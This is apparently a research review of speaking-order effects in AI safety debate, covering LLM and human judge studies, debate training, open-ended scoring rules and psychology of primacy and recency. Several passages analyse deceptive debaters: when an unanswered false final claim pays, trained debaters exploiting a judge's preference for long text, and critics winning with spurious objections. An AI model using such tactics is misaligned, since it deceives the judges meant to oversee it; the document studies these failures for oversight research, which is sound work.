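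Accuracy is the wrong measure for that conclusion, because an advantage for the second speaker helps honest and dishonest debaters alike. Suppose a judge picks the honest debater in 70% of simultaneous debates. In sequential debates, where Bob speaks second, the judge picks the honest debater 80% of the time when it is Bob and 60% of the time when it is Alice. If each debater defends the correct answer in half the debates, accuracy is 70% in both formats. But Bob wins 60% of the sequential debates, because he wins 80% when he is honest and 40% when he is not.

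To detect this, a study has to report how often each seat wins, or split accuracy by whether the correct side spoke first or second. In Liu and colleagues' study, human judges were right 63% of the time when the correct side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, a difference that an average over both orders would have hidden.

An advantage like Bob's may do little harm in training, because both debaters still win 40 percentage points more often when they are honest (80% versus 40% for Bob, 60% versus 20% for Alice). The difference is the same in the simultaneous format (70% versus 30%). The incentive to be honest disappears only when the advantage is so large that the verdict hardly depends on what anyone argues. If Bob won 98% of his debates when honest and 95% when dishonest, honesty would raise his win rate by only 3 points.

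### The second debater's advantage on moral questions

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, counted wins by seat. They used 145 questions without a correct answer, mostly moral dilemmas, such as whether a scientist should continue a project that the military is likely to use for mass destruction. Four models debated in every pairing, with three turns per debater, and Claude 3.5 Haiku judged.

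Each of the six pairings produced 290 sequential debates, so the second speaker would be expected to win about 145 by chance. Significance at the 5% level requires about 163 wins, or 56%. The second speaker won more than half the debates in every pairing, and the excess was highly significant in all but OpenAI's o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash. That pairing was also the most lopsided, with o3 winning 76% of the debates, so there was less room for speaking order to matter.

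But the first speaker also chose which stance to defend, leaving the other to the second speaker. Before choosing, the first speaker read a description of the judge that the researchers had written to conflict with the model's own beliefs. One description presented the judge as a vindictive person who favored vigilante justice. The models often switched stance to please this imaginary judge. The real judge never saw the description and had instructions to be objective.

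So the first speaker may often have picked the stance that was harder to argue persuasively. If Claude 3.5 Haiku shared the debaters' original beliefs, which seems plausible because it is also a language model trained in a similar way, the second speaker often got the stance the judge already preferred.

The stance mattered a great deal to this judge. In the simultaneous debates, where each model defended both stances, the judge picked the same stance in 84.5% of the trials on a given question, regardless of who was defending it. Suppose the first speaker chose the less popular stance 60% of the time. The second speaker would then win

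0.6 × 0.845 + 0.4 × 0.155 ≈ 57%

of the debates even if the order had no effect at all. That would already be enough for a significant result.

Carro and colleagues reran each debate with the other model opening, so each model spoke first equally often. They argue that this rules out effects of how the stances were assigned. However, the new opener also chose its own stance after reading about the same kind of judge, so both openers could make the same mistake. And when the two models chose opposite stances, each argued the same side in both runs, so the 290 debates were less independent than the significance test assumes.

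The result could reflect a real order effect, but a poor choice of stance could explain much of it. Assigning stances at random and running each debate in both orders would separate the two explanations. Carro and colleagues instead took the result as a reason to avoid the sequential format. In their 2026 study of human and language-model judges, they ran only simultaneous debates and swapped the order of the arguments.

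### When the debaters are also the voters

Many researchers use "debate" for a different arrangement, in which several models discuss a question, may change their answers, and vote at the end. In this setting, the first speaker seems to have the advantage. In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) grouped two copies of a weaker model with one stronger model. The models spoke in a fixed order for four rounds, and the majority of their final answers became the group's answer. The experiment covered ten combinations of models and 798 multiple-choice questions.

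To measure influence, the researchers looked at questions where the weaker and stronger models gave different answers when working alone and the group ended up with one of those two answers. The group ended up with the stronger model's answer 79.8% of the time when that model spoke first, but only 58.8% when it spoke last. The group's overall accuracy was 68.8% when the stronger model spoke first and 66.4% when it spoke last.

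This is consistent with a last-speaker advantage in front of a judge. In a group that votes, later speakers have read the first model's answer and can adopt it. A stronger model that speaks last in such a group also faces two copies of the weaker model that may already have agreed with each other. Debaters in AI debate have to keep their sides, so an opening speech can only persuade the judge, who reads everything else before deciding.

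Another test supports the idea that last speakers lose influence because they give in to earlier speakers. When Xu and colleagues prompted the stronger model to be less agreeable but still had it speak last, its influence rose by 9.6 percentage points and the group's accuracy by 1.6.

The advantage of speaking first also seems to depend on the models talking to each other. Xu and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhang and colleagues (2026) in which models read independently written opinions before revising their answers. The position of the opinions in the text varied, and later ones had more influence. A model may therefore give more weight to later opinions when it reads a finished set, while the first speaker still leads a discussion because everyone else responds to what it said.

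### Swapping the answers and randomising the order

Khan and colleagues recommended judging each simultaneous debate with the answers in both orders, because their judges systematically preferred either the first or the second answer. This doubles the number of judgments needed.

Kenton and colleagues (2024) compared running each question once, with the order of the answers chosen at random, against running it in both orders. Average accuracy did not differ significantly, and using both orders made the results only slightly less variable. Part of the disagreement with Khan and colleagues probably arises because that team's single-order tests always listed the correct answer first, so a judge biased toward first answers would have looked more accurate than it was.

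Neither method makes the judge less biased. Kenton and colleagues' judges often preferred one position, more so in debates than when they answered questions directly or heard a single adviser. Using both orders left this preference as strong as before, but it no longer favoured the correct answer or the wrong one on average.

Randomizing the order of the answers is enough for an experiment that reports averages, but training also uses the verdicts on individual debates. Suppose a judge can't decide a hard question and picks whichever answer comes first. If the order is random, one debater gets the full reward by luck. If the judge sees both orders and the researchers average the verdicts, each debater gets half. The debaters learn nothing from this, but it doesn't favor the wrong one. Judging twice may therefore be worth the extra computation in training, even where it adds little to a measurement.

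In a small trial, Liu, Liu and He tried an even simpler remedy. They told GPT-3.5 to write an evaluation of the debate before its verdict and not to let the order of the responses affect its judgment. GPT-3.5 then favoured Pro even more than it had when the researchers shuffled the two options. They suspect that the instruction introduced a new bias in the opposite direction instead of removing the old one.

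### How much later rounds add

When debaters have only been prompted to argue, debates with several rounds mostly haven't led to better verdicts than opening statements alone, as they should if judges make good use of rebuttals. Kenton and colleagues (2024) cut their debates from three rounds to one and found no significant change in judge accuracy. Khan and colleagues had seen the same with questions about short stories, possibly because a good quotation in the opening statement often settles such a question.

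In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) tried to find out which part of a debate helps the judge. They also used stories the judge could not read, and compared a two-round simultaneous debate with three arrangements in which no one could answer anyone else.

| What the judge reads | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| One adviser, who argues for either answer | 68% |
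| Two advisers in separate transcripts, with the scores averaged | 72% |
| Two advisers in the same transcript, neither seeing the other's speeches | 75% |
| Two debaters who see each other's opening statements | 77% |

Most of the improvement comes from hearing both sides and comparing them directly. Letting the speakers respond to each other accounts for at most the last two points, and perhaps less, because the debaters were also trained differently from the advisers. Verdicts were as accurate after one-round debates, which allowed no refutation, as after two-round debates.

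The judge may also fail to use a good refutation when it gets one. Kenton and colleagues (2024) read 24 debates that their strongest judge had decided wrongly. Twelve were logic puzzles, and in 11 of the 12 the judge had made a logical error of its own. The honest debater had often pointed out the flaw in the opponent's argument.

Elasky and colleagues used newer models and found in May 2026 that rebuttals made no measurable difference. In their debates, a proposer answers a problem and a critic says whether the answer is right. Both then argue over two simultaneous rounds. The study compared this with a shorter version in which the judge sees only the answer and the critic's first response. For the three pairings of debaters and judges where debate helped, the two versions led to the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases.

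The shorter version still includes a reply, since the critic has read the proposer's answer, but the proposer can't respond to the criticism. Giving the critic the last word in this way made the judge no less accurate. However, these judges could see the whole problem and usually checked the critic's claims themselves.

On the other two pairings, the judges checked claims less often. When gpt-oss-20B reached a correct verdict, it had done some checking of its own only 16% of the time in the short version, compared with 31% in the full debate. For Qwen3-4B the figures were 25% and 53%. The extra rounds may have prompted these judges to check more, but this didn't make their verdicts more accurate.

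If rebuttals hardly change the verdict, one more at the end can't matter much either. Any large order effect in experiments like these would more likely come from how the judge responds to position than from the lack of a reply. This may not hold for debaters that have learned what persuades the judge.

### Debaters trained to win

The AI debaters in most of these experiments were general-purpose models following instructions. Nobody had rewarded them for winning, so they had no particular incentive to save an argument for the last turn. Training them to win could change this, because it reinforces whatever persuades the judge.

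Arnesen and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, in the simultaneous format. At each turn the model wrote two versions of its speech, and the researchers played out the rest of the debate from each. Training then favoured the version that left the judge more confident in the side it argued for. The fully trained model won 67% of its debates against versions from other stages of training, up from 31% before this training. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points, and the debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the stories.

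With simultaneous turns, both debaters end with a speech that the other can't answer. In one published transcript, they argue about why a family in a science-fiction story is travelling. In the last round, the debater who argues that the family wants to make money adds a new quotation, in which the grandfather complains about "these '23 models", and says it shows dissatisfaction with an investment. The reading is strained, but the opponent has no turn left to dispute it. A single transcript can't show whether training made such moves more common, but if it did, both sides had the same opportunity to make them. The researchers also showed the two debaters to the judge in random order, so neither could learn to rely on its position.

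Kenton and colleagues (2026) trained their model in a sequential format, with Alice solving mathematics problems and Bob criticising her solutions. At each training step, they picked one turn, kept everything before it fixed, and compared several versions of that turn. The judge scored each version of Alice's solution only after reading Bob's criticism. Alice had no chance to reply to Bob before the judge scored his criticism, so she couldn't expose a false claim in it.

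In early runs without a word limit, Bob's criticisms became much longer and he won almost every time. Alice would then lose whether or not she was honest, so she had little reason to solve the problem correctly. The researchers attribute this to the judge's preference for long texts and consider this kind of exploitation the likely default result of debate training. Limiting Bob to 150 words or fewer prevented it but made it harder for him to explain a subtle error.

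It's hard to say how much of Bob's success came from speaking last, because he was always both the critic and the last speaker. In the runs with a weakened judge, Bob and Alice each made accusations when they had the final turn, which suggests that the final turn itself may encourage such tactics. But neither Kenton's team nor Arnesen's trained the same debaters in both formats, so there is no figure for how much a trained debater gains from the last word.

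Kenton and colleagues' experiment does show that a reply can help in training even if it adds little when models are only prompted. In comparison runs without Bob to answer her, Alice learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and her accuracy fell after an early peak. With a word-limited Bob, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without Bob and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded her for matching the answer key. The gain from adding Bob is small, but avoiding the later decline matters more, because in real use there would be no answer key to show when to stop training.

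Wells and colleagues (2026) had less success with a similar arrangement. According to Kenton and colleagues, the solver in that study became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. The problems were also easier, and the model could solve most of them before training, so the researchers limited its reasoning to 768 tokens (roughly 500 to 600 words) to leave room for improvement. Easy problems may encourage false criticism. If nine out of ten solutions are correct, an honest critic can win only one debate in ten, and a critic can win more only by persuading the judge that correct solutions are wrong.

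## People as judges of AI debates

The people who judged Liu and colleagues' detective debates at Brown University leaned towards whoever spoke first, unlike GPT-3.5, which leaned towards whoever spoke last. Each of the 369 judges read one debate between two language models. One model accused the real culprit in a short mystery story, and the other accused an innocent suspect. The judges never saw the story. Each side retold the events, then made its accusation, then gave a rebuttal, so the second speaker's rebuttal came last. Judges received $4.50, plus 50 cents if they picked the right side.

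When the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first, 63% of judges were right, compared with 41% when that debater spoke second. In most of the debates, the researchers had given one side a rhetorical device, such as needless jargon or a logical fallacy. Among the 72 people who judged debates without such a device, the figures were 75% and 32%. Across all the debates, the first speaker won about 61% of verdicts.

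Using a device moved verdicts towards the side that used it by 8.6 percentage points on average. First speakers who used one won 67% of the time and second speakers who used one won 50%, so the second speaker needed a device to win half the time.

The experiment's design gives several reasons not to take the result at face value, as evidence that having the last word loses a debater votes when the judge is a person.

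### Order or story

The debates came from only four stories. The debater accusing the real culprit always spoke first in two of them and always second in the other two. Liu and colleagues argue that this balance keeps speaking order separate from correctness. But comparing the two orders also means comparing two pairs of stories, and if one pair was easier to judge, the difference would look like an effect of speaking order.

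The reported significance (p < 0.001) shows only that judges did better on one pair of stories than on the other, which either speaking order or story difficulty could explain. Suppose order has no effect and the four stories differ in difficulty. There are six ways to choose the two stories in which the culprit's accuser speaks first, and one of the six selects the two easiest. A pattern like the one at Brown would then appear by chance one time in six. Using more stories would make that less likely, but recruiting more judges wouldn't.

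The table compares the four stories. The figures for human judges cover the 242 whose written explanations the researchers analysed. The figures for language models cover only the debates without added devices. The last column gives the culprit's share of the guilty votes for the two suspects in the debate. These votes come from a mystery website where readers of the full stories vote on each suspect.

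| Story | Culprit's accuser speaks | Human judges right | Language models right | Readers' votes for the culprit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Our Quarterback Is Missing | First | 72% | 3 of 6 | 84% |
| The Diamond Necklace | First | 66% | 2 of 6 | 53% |
| The Missing Briefcase | Second | 29% | 3 of 6 | 58% |
| The Mystery of the Leprechaun's Trophy | Second | 51% | 5 of 6 | 86% |

The readers' votes are evidence that the order effect is real. The culprit received an average of 68% of their votes in the first pair of stories and 72% in the second, so neither pair was clearly harder for people who read the whole text. The language models did slightly better on the second pair, but six verdicts per story is very little evidence, and models may have their own position biases.

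However, a story can lose its best clue when two debaters retell it. In "The Diamond Necklace", the thief wore pointed heels that left marks in thick carpet. Judges who based their verdict on physical evidence like this were right 29 times out of 34, while the others were right 4 times out of 16. The two stories in which the culprit's accuser spoke second contained little physical evidence, and only three judges cited any. In "The Missing Briefcase", the case against the thief, a railway porter, rests on his age, his reserve and his well-fitting uniform. That may be enough to convince someone who reads the whole mystery but not someone who reads a short debate about it.

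A first-speaker advantage is therefore plausible, but its size can't be determined from these data. The gap between 75% and 32% is the least reliable figure because it comes from only four transcripts, with about 18 readers each.

### What the last turn could contain

Even if the order effect here were real, we could learn little from it about false claims in a final turn, because the rules barred debaters from inventing facts and from introducing new evidence in rebuttals.

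The way the researchers produced the rebuttals also removed most of the usual advantage of speaking last. Their prompt gave the model a fixed summary of the opponent's accusation and told it to answer that instead of the opponent's actual words. Each side used its rebuttal to argue that the other side's suspect was innocent. The second speaker didn't respond to the first speaker's rebuttal, so neither side's defence of a suspect was answered. Although the speeches appeared one after the other, the debaters had the same chances to reply as in a simultaneous debate.

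This leaves mostly a test of whether people favour the case they read first. The debates ran to roughly 600 to 800 words, and judges could reopen earlier turns before deciding, so they had little need to rely on memory. The result doesn't show how judges would react to a damaging claim that the other side had no chance to answer. A judge who slightly favours first speakers might still believe a false claim like Bob's about the bridge.

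The same feature would make the problem with the stories easy to fix. No speech here depends on the other side's wording, unlike in most sequential debates, so researchers could show the same debates in both orders with little or no rewriting and compare the orders within each story.

### Who sets the scene

Since the judges hadn't read the mystery, the first speaker introduced them to the people and events. The researchers told both debaters to retell the story using facts that suited their side, without yet accusing anyone. By the time the second speaker retold the story, the judges already had a version of events in mind.

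If this explains the result, first speakers benefit from introducing an unfamiliar case, and may have no such advantage when the judge already knows the background. A neutral summary before the first turn should then remove most of the gap. The Brown data can't test this, because every debate about a given story began with the same two openings. Michael and colleagues had tried to avoid the problem by having their debaters write opening statements simultaneously, so that one side couldn't frame the question and a dishonest second speaker couldn't build a story around what the honest debater had just written.

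The Brown judges were right only 52% of the time overall, hardly better than guessing. Both sides followed the same template and had the same number of reasons, except where the added device was extra length. When the arguments leave a judge undecided, even a weak preference for the first speaker can decide the verdict, though it might change few verdicts in debates where the judge can usually tell who is right.

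### Debates that end when the judge chooses

Bob could plan his false claim about the bridge because he knew which turn would be last. In the debates that Michael and colleagues ran in 2023, nobody knew in advance when the last turn would come. The debaters were people, many of them from New York University's debate team, and they argued about science-fiction stories that the judge could not read.

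The judge began by giving each answer a probability. After the debaters made simultaneous opening statements, the judge could comment and ask questions. The judge then updated the probabilities and chose whether to stop or accept a penalty for another round. In each further round, debater A spoke and debater B replied. The judge saw neither speech until both were ready, because dishonest debaters often took longer to write and the delay could have given them away. The judge therefore could not stop the debate between A's speech and B's reply.

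The judge's score was

log₂ *p* − 0.05*t*,

where *p* is the probability the judge finally gave to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. The penalty was there because an unlimited debate could end up revealing the whole story. It was fairly mild: a judge who was 90% sure would gain by continuing if another round was likely to make that 92%. Each debater scored log₂ of the final probability of their own answer, with no penalty for length. Otherwise a debater who expected to lose would have had a reason to lose quickly.

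In pilot debates, the researchers let debaters continue until both agreed to stop, similar to the 2018 rule that a debate runs until one side resigns. Those debates often ended too early because honest debaters overestimated how convincing their case already was.

To see how an uncertain ending discourages lying, suppose Bob is debater B and the judge gives his wrong answer a probability of 40%. He considers inventing a fact. If Alice never answers it, the judge's probability will rise to 80%, and if she exposes it, it will drop to 5%. Bob's score would be −1.32 without the lie, −0.32 with a successful lie and −4.32 with an exposed one. He can gain 1 point or lose 3. If *s* is the chance that the judge stops after this round, and Alice is sure to expose the lie in the next one, lying pays only when

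*s* × 1 > (1 − *s*) × 3, which means *s* > 0.75.

With a fixed number of rounds, *s* is 1 in the last round, so Bob gains points by lying then. The New York debates lasted 2.7 rounds on average. If judges had been equally likely to stop after each round, *s* would have been about 0.37, and Bob would have lost 1.5 points on average by lying.

This result depends partly on the scoring rule. If Bob's score were the judge's probability instead of its logarithm, he would do better by lying whenever *s* was above 0.47. The logarithm gives him a very low score if the judge ends up almost certain he is wrong.

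Alice needs less discouragement because Bob always speaks after her in the same round and can expose her at once. Bob has the last word whenever the judge stops, but if the ending is uncertain, he can't count on a particular speech being the last.

### Where the protection fails

A debater who is already behind has less to lose by lying. If the judge gives Bob's answer only 10%, and the lie would either raise this to 50% or lower it to 5%, he would gain 2.3 points or lose 1. Lying then raises his expected score whenever *s* is above 0.30, so a 37% chance of stopping is now high enough to make the lie worthwhile.

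The threat also depends on Alice finding the lie. In the first example, if she would expose it only one time in four, Bob neither gains nor loses on average by lying, however long the debate runs. If she would expose it less often, he gains. Uncertainty about when the debate ends therefore doesn't deter obfuscated arguments, whose flaws an opponent usually can't locate.

Debaters may also be able to guess when the judge will stop. In the New York debates, they could see the judge's probabilities and comments after every round. One published debate is about why a Russian spy sold weapons to some Cubans. When the judge gave debater A's answer a probability of 60%, the judge also told A that showing the sale was part of a plan to frame the Cubans would win the debate. A then quoted a passage in which the spy plants the Cubans' invoice in a stolen car. The judge raised the probability to 99%,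 and the debate ended. A's answer was correct, but a dishonest debater would have had the same hint.

B's last speech in that debate was taken up by a long quotation the judge had demanded. The judge then sided with A and gave as one reason that B hadn't contested A's evidence. Although the ending was open, B's silence was weak evidence, because B had used the space to do what the judge asked.

The lengths of the debates suggest that their endings were somewhat predictable. The standard deviation was 1.1 rounds, but it would have been about 2.1 if judges had stopped with the same probability after every round. With enough experience, debaters could probably have learned roughly when to expect the end, though nothing in the study shows that they used this.

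Another weakness is that the lie itself can end the debate, because judges stop when they feel sure and a bold claim is meant to make them sure. Under the scoring rule, a judge who is more than about 99.4% confident can't expect to gain by continuing, because even complete certainty would be worth less than the 0.05 penalty. Bob can therefore raise *s* by making his claim more convincing. In 8% of the wrong verdicts in debates (about two cases), the judge stopped immediately after switching sides, before anyone could respond to the reasoning behind the switch.

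Confident judges are not reliably right. In the New York debates, judges who were at least 95% confident were right 88% of the time. In the Brown study, the most confident judges were right less than half the time. A rule that lets people stop when they feel sure could have ended many of the Brown debates on the wrong answer.

Michael and colleagues suggest requiring at least one more round after the opening statements and after any switch in which answer the judge favours. A claim that reversed the verdict would then always get a reply, but one that moved a judge from 60% to 95% in favour of the same answer might not.

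Alternatively, a computer could end the debate at random, with the same chance after each round. Neither the judge's comments nor Bob's claim would then reveal or affect when it ended. But if that chance were one in three, a third of Bob's false claims would still go unanswered, and the Bob who was at 10% would still do better by lying.

### How much an open ending adds

Judges in the New York debates were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they questioned a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. This result, from 2023, was the first evidence that debate helps people find the truth on a realistic task. Two earlier experiments by Parrish and colleagues (2022), which also used questions about stories, found no significant benefit from debates of one or two turns. Michael and colleagues think the open ending may partly explain the difference, since their debaters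 always had to expect another reply.

But much else differed between the experiments. Parrish and colleagues let their judges skim the story for 90 seconds, which left the debaters with less to add. Their judges also could not ask questions. The open ending may have contributed little.

Later work shows that people can benefit from debates with a fixed ending. A 2026 study by Carro and colleagues used three simultaneous rounds, so both debaters knew which speech would be their last. The topics were scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as lab-grown embryo models. Debate raised human accuracy to 57.6%, whereas accuracy with a single adviser went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance. The final accuracy is far below 84%, but these judges started with mistaken beliefs more often and had no verified quotations, so the difference is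 weak evidence about the effect of the ending.

None of these experiments varied only whether one side could answer the final statement. Parrish and colleagues' second experiment comes closest because it added a round of counterarguments, but it did so for both sides. A direct test could use finished debates in which the last speaker makes a new claim, true in some and false in others. Half the judges would read the debate as it stands, and the other half would also read a reply. The test would need nearly 400 judges in each group, more than the whole Brown study had, to detect an increase in accuracy from 50% to 60% with reasonable reliability.

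## Order effects in persuasion experiments

Since the 1920s, psychologists have tested whether the first or the last of two opposing messages persuades more. In most experiments, people receive one message for each side of an issue and then state their opinion. Half receive the messages in one order and half in the other. The messages are fixed in advance and neither answers the other, so any difference between the two groups comes from position alone. These experiments therefore help separate the effect of a final turn's position from the effect of nobody being able to reply to it.

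### The law of primacy

Frederick Lund ran the first of these experiments in 1925. He gave people opposing messages on four topics, and on every topic they were afterwards more favourable to the side presented first. This became known as the law of primacy in persuasion, which holds that, other things being equal, the side that goes first persuades more people.

Later experiments cast doubt on the law of primacy. Cromwell used a similar design in 1950 and found that the second message had more effect, according to Hale (1982) in *The Effect of Speaking Order on Success in Forensics Competition*. In 1957 Carl Hovland and his colleagues at Yale published *The Order of Presentation in Persuasion*, in which they found primacy on only one of the four topics they tested. By the time of Lawson (1968), in *Order of Presentation as a Factor in Jury Persuasion*, researchers were asking under what conditions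 primacy occurred rather than whether it was a law.

Some researchers tried to list the conditions that produce primacy or recency. One such list from 1967, described in *Why Should the Prosecutor Get the Last Word?* (Mitchell, 2000), links primacy to controversial, interesting or highly familiar issues, and recency to dull or moderately unfamiliar ones. Mitchell tried to apply the list to criminal trials but gave up, because a case is both familiar and unfamiliar to jurors. They know from television what an alibi is, but they have never heard of the defendant. A judge in an AI debate is in much the same position, familiar with short stories or bridges in general but not with the one being debated.

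Primacy is more dependable when people form an impression of a person. In a classic experiment, people read a list of adjectives that started with words like "intelligent" and "kind" and ended with words like "stingy" and "angry". They liked the person described better than people who read the same list in reverse order. Psychologists have offered several explanations. The early words may change what the later ones mean, so that an intelligent person's anger looks like impatience with incompetence. Readers may discount later words that don't fit, or stop paying attention. According to Mitchell, the most recent explanation is that readers quickly form a theory of the person and interpret everything else in its light. That could also explain why first speakers did better in the Brown study.

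### Two messages and two delays

Norman Miller and Donald Campbell (1959) thought that forgetting could explain the mixed results. People forget quickly at first and then more slowly. If two messages come a week apart and people give their opinion right after the second, the second is fresh and most of the first has faded. If they hear both messages on the same day and give their opinion a week later, both have faded about equally.

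LibreTexts' *Primacy and Recency Effects* describes an experiment on order effects that used the transcript of a real trial, in which someone sought damages over a defective vaporizer. The researchers edited the transcript to put each side's material in a single block. The same speaker recorded both blocks, which were about equally long, and each side went first for half of the listeners. Some listeners heard the blocks back to back, and others heard them a week apart. Some gave their opinion right after the second block, and others gave it a week later.

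The table shows the predicted effects of forgetting if a message's strength after *t* days were 1/(1 + *t*), with half an hour between blocks heard back to back. The formula is only an illustration, but it falls steeply and then flattens, as a forgetting curve should. The last column gives Miller and Campbell's results.

| Between messages | Before judging | Strength of first | Strength of second | Second's lead | Result |
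|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | No delay | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.02 | No clear order effect |
| No delay | One week | 0.125 | 0.125 | Under 0.001 | Primacy |
| One week | No delay | 0.125 | 1.00 | 0.875 | Recency |
| One week | One week | 0.067 | 0.125 | 0.058 | No clear order effect |

Any curve of this shape implies the most recency in the third row and the least in the second. How the first row compares with the fourth depends on how steep the curve is, and Miller and Campbell made no prediction about that pair. Their predictions for the other five pairs all held for listeners' opinions, but held only partly for a test of what listeners recognised from the case, where the delay before the test made little difference.

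The primacy in the second row is harder to explain. If both messages fade along the same curve, the second is never weaker than the first, so forgetting can produce only recency or no order effect. The first message must have some other lasting advantage. Norman Anderson, who published an experiment the same year, suggested that an opinion has one part that moves with each new argument and soon moves back, and another that forms during the earlier arguments and then barely changes. A judge who waits a week would be left mostly with the part that formed early.

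Later experiments support the effect of the time between messages more than the effect of delaying the judgment. Hale reports that Insko (1964) repeated all four conditions with another legal case. Recency grew with the time between messages, but delaying the judgment made no difference. In *Attitude Change in Relation to the Primacy-Recency Problem and Retention-Acceptance Factors*, Johnson (1970) gave students written arguments for and against pass-fail grading and found neither recency immediately afterward nor primacy after a week.

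Memory also mattered less than Miller and Campbell's account requires. In Johnson's data, the amount students recalled had a correlation of 0.09 with their final opinions, which accounts for less than 1% of the differences in those opinions. How much they accepted the arguments had a correlation of 0.46, which accounts for about 21%. So opinions may well depend on timing without depending on how much people remember.

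A judge who reads a whole debate in one sitting and decides immediately matches the first row of the table, where the second message has almost no lead. Forgetting should therefore help the last speaker little, and even less if the judge can scroll back. It could matter if a debate ran for days and the judge decided as soon as the last speech arrived. Forgetting is also unlikely to explain GPT-3.5's preference for last speakers, since a language model has access to the full transcript when it gives its verdict.

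### The belief-adjustment model

Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn (1992) proposed a model in which order can matter even if no time passes between messages. They assume that a person carries forward only a current belief, called the anchor, and adjusts it for each new piece of evidence. The person need not remember how the anchor got to where it is. If *S* is the belief, from 0 to 1, and *s* is the strength of a piece of evidence, from −1 to +1, then

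*S*ₖ = *S*ₖ₋₁ + *w*ₖ*s*ₖ.

The weight *w*ₖ depends on the direction of the evidence:

- *w*ₖ = *β*(1 − *S*ₖ₋₁) if the evidence supports the claim
- *w*ₖ = *αS*ₖ₋₁ if it counts against the claim

Here *α* and *β* are the person's sensitivity to each kind of evidence, from 0 (ignores it) to 1 (fully sensitive). In this model, evidence against a claim has more effect the more strongly the person believes the claim. Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues state the same prediction in *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment*: the larger the anchor (the person's current belief), the greater the impact of the same disconfirming information.

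Suppose a fully sensitive judge starts with a belief of 0.5 and sees evidence of +0.5, then −0.5. The first item moves the belief half the distance to 1, to 0.75, and the second halves it to 0.375. In the reverse order, the belief drops to 0.25 and then rises to 0.625. In both cases, the judge ends up on the side of the last item. Under Bayes' rule, two opposite items of equal strength would cancel, and the belief would return to 0.5 in either order.

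The size of the gap follows from a little algebra. Take evidence of +*a* and −*b* and a starting belief *S*. With full sensitivity, the belief ends at

- *a*(1 − *b*) + *S*(1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) if the unfavourable item comes last
- *a* + *S*(1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) if the favourable item comes last

The difference is *ab*, whatever the judge believed at the start. In the example it is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. With lower sensitivity it is *αβab*, so a judge half as sensitive to both kinds of evidence shows a quarter of the effect. Two items that point the same way give the same result in either order.

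More rounds don't help such a judge. If the two sides keep alternating items of +0.5 and −0.5, the judge's belief settles into swinging between one third and two thirds, and the judge decides for whoever spoke last. The difference in final belief between the two speaking orders grows from 0.25 after one item each to 0.33 in a long debate. However long the debate, this judge would fail Irving and colleagues' test of whether the verdict stops swinging by the end.

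The model also shows why an unanswered claim could do the most damage to a debater who has argued well. Suppose Alice has raised the judge's belief that the bridge should stay open to 0.9, and Bob's claim about the invented cables counts as −0.5. The belief falls by half, to 0.45, and Alice loses. Under Bayes' rule, a claim strong enough to move a judge from 0.5 to 0.25 would move one at 0.9 only to 0.75, and Alice would still win.

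A refuted claim can hurt its side more than it helped. Mitchell describes a mock-trial experiment in which one witness changed people's minds, and they then learned that the witness was unreliable. They ended up more opposed to that witness's side than if the witness had never testified. A debater runs this risk by making a false claim in an early round, but not in the final turn, when the opponent can no longer refute it.

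### Judging after each item or once at the end

In the examples so far, the judge revises a belief after every item. Someone who judges only once could instead combine all the evidence first and adjust the starting belief in a single step:

*S* = *S*₀ + *w* × (combined strength of all the evidence).

If +0.5 and −0.5 combine to zero, the judge stays at 0.5 in either order. If the first item gets 60% of the weight and the second 40%, the combined strength is 0.1 toward the first item, so a fully sensitive judge ends at 0.55 when the positive item comes first and 0.45 when the negative item does. Judging once can therefore produce primacy, though in this example the effect is much smaller than the recency effect from judging step by step.

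People don't always combine evidence in this way when asked to. Hogarth and Einhorn assume that they fall back on revising step by step when the evidence is long or complicated, because keeping all of it in mind is too hard. Their survey of earlier experiments, as Mitchell summarises it, showed this pattern:

| Evidence | Opinion after each item | One opinion at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Simple, 2 to 12 items | Recency | Primacy |
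| Simple, more than 17 items | Primacy | Primacy |
| Complex | Recency | Recency |

The Brown judges gave one verdict on six short speeches. The table predicts the primacy that Liu and colleagues reported if the speeches count as simple evidence, and recency if they count as complex. The model has no precise threshold for complexity, so it is easy to fit to a result afterwards and harder to use for prediction. Mitchell also points out that nobody had tested a long series of complex evidence with one judgment at the end, which is what a jury faces and a judge of a long technical debate would face.

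According to Bond, Carlson and colleagues (2006), Hastie and Park (1986) distinguish judgments that people form as information arrives from judgments they later make from memory. The first kind tends towards primacy and the second towards recency. This seems to contradict Hogarth and Einhorn, who associate judging along the way with recency. The two theories may be compatible if Hogarth and Einhorn's recency effect comes from having to state an opinion each time. A person who has to write down a number after each item has to react to that item, whereas someone who silently forms a view can ignore later items.

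Asking judges for their opinion repeatedly during a debate may favour whoever speaks last. Michael and colleagues asked their judges for new probabilities after every round, which may have given the last speaker an advantage. Irving and colleagues' test asks for an opinion after each statement, which could create some of the swing the test is supposed to detect. Comparing these judges with others who read the same debates but answered only once would show how large the effect is.

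### How well the model holds up

The prediction that conflicting evidence produces recency has been well supported. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reports significant recency when the evidence conflicted. The effect was larger when the two items differed more in strength, as the product *ab* implies. Training people to understand the task did not remove the effect.

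Practice with feedback did not remove the order effect either. In *Order Effects and Frequency Learning in Belief Updating* (Zhang, Johnson and Wang, 1996), 40 students played the captain of a naval ship with an unknown plane approaching. They learned whether the plane was on a commercial route and whether it answered a radio warning by identifying itself as a commercial flight, then decided whether it was friendly or hostile and found out if they were right. Each student did this 50 times, always receiving the two clues in the same order. When one clue was reassuring and the other was not, the plane was equally likely to be friendly or hostile.

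The students learned most of these odds reasonably well, but the order of the clues still affected their judgments. When the plane was off the commercial routes but gave a reassuring answer, students who got the answer last called it friendly more often than students who got it first. For the opposite combination, the difference was in the same direction but not significant. On a questionnaire afterwards, the students rated a plane with conflicting clues, giving a new rating after each clue, and the last clue again had the larger influence (p < 0.001).

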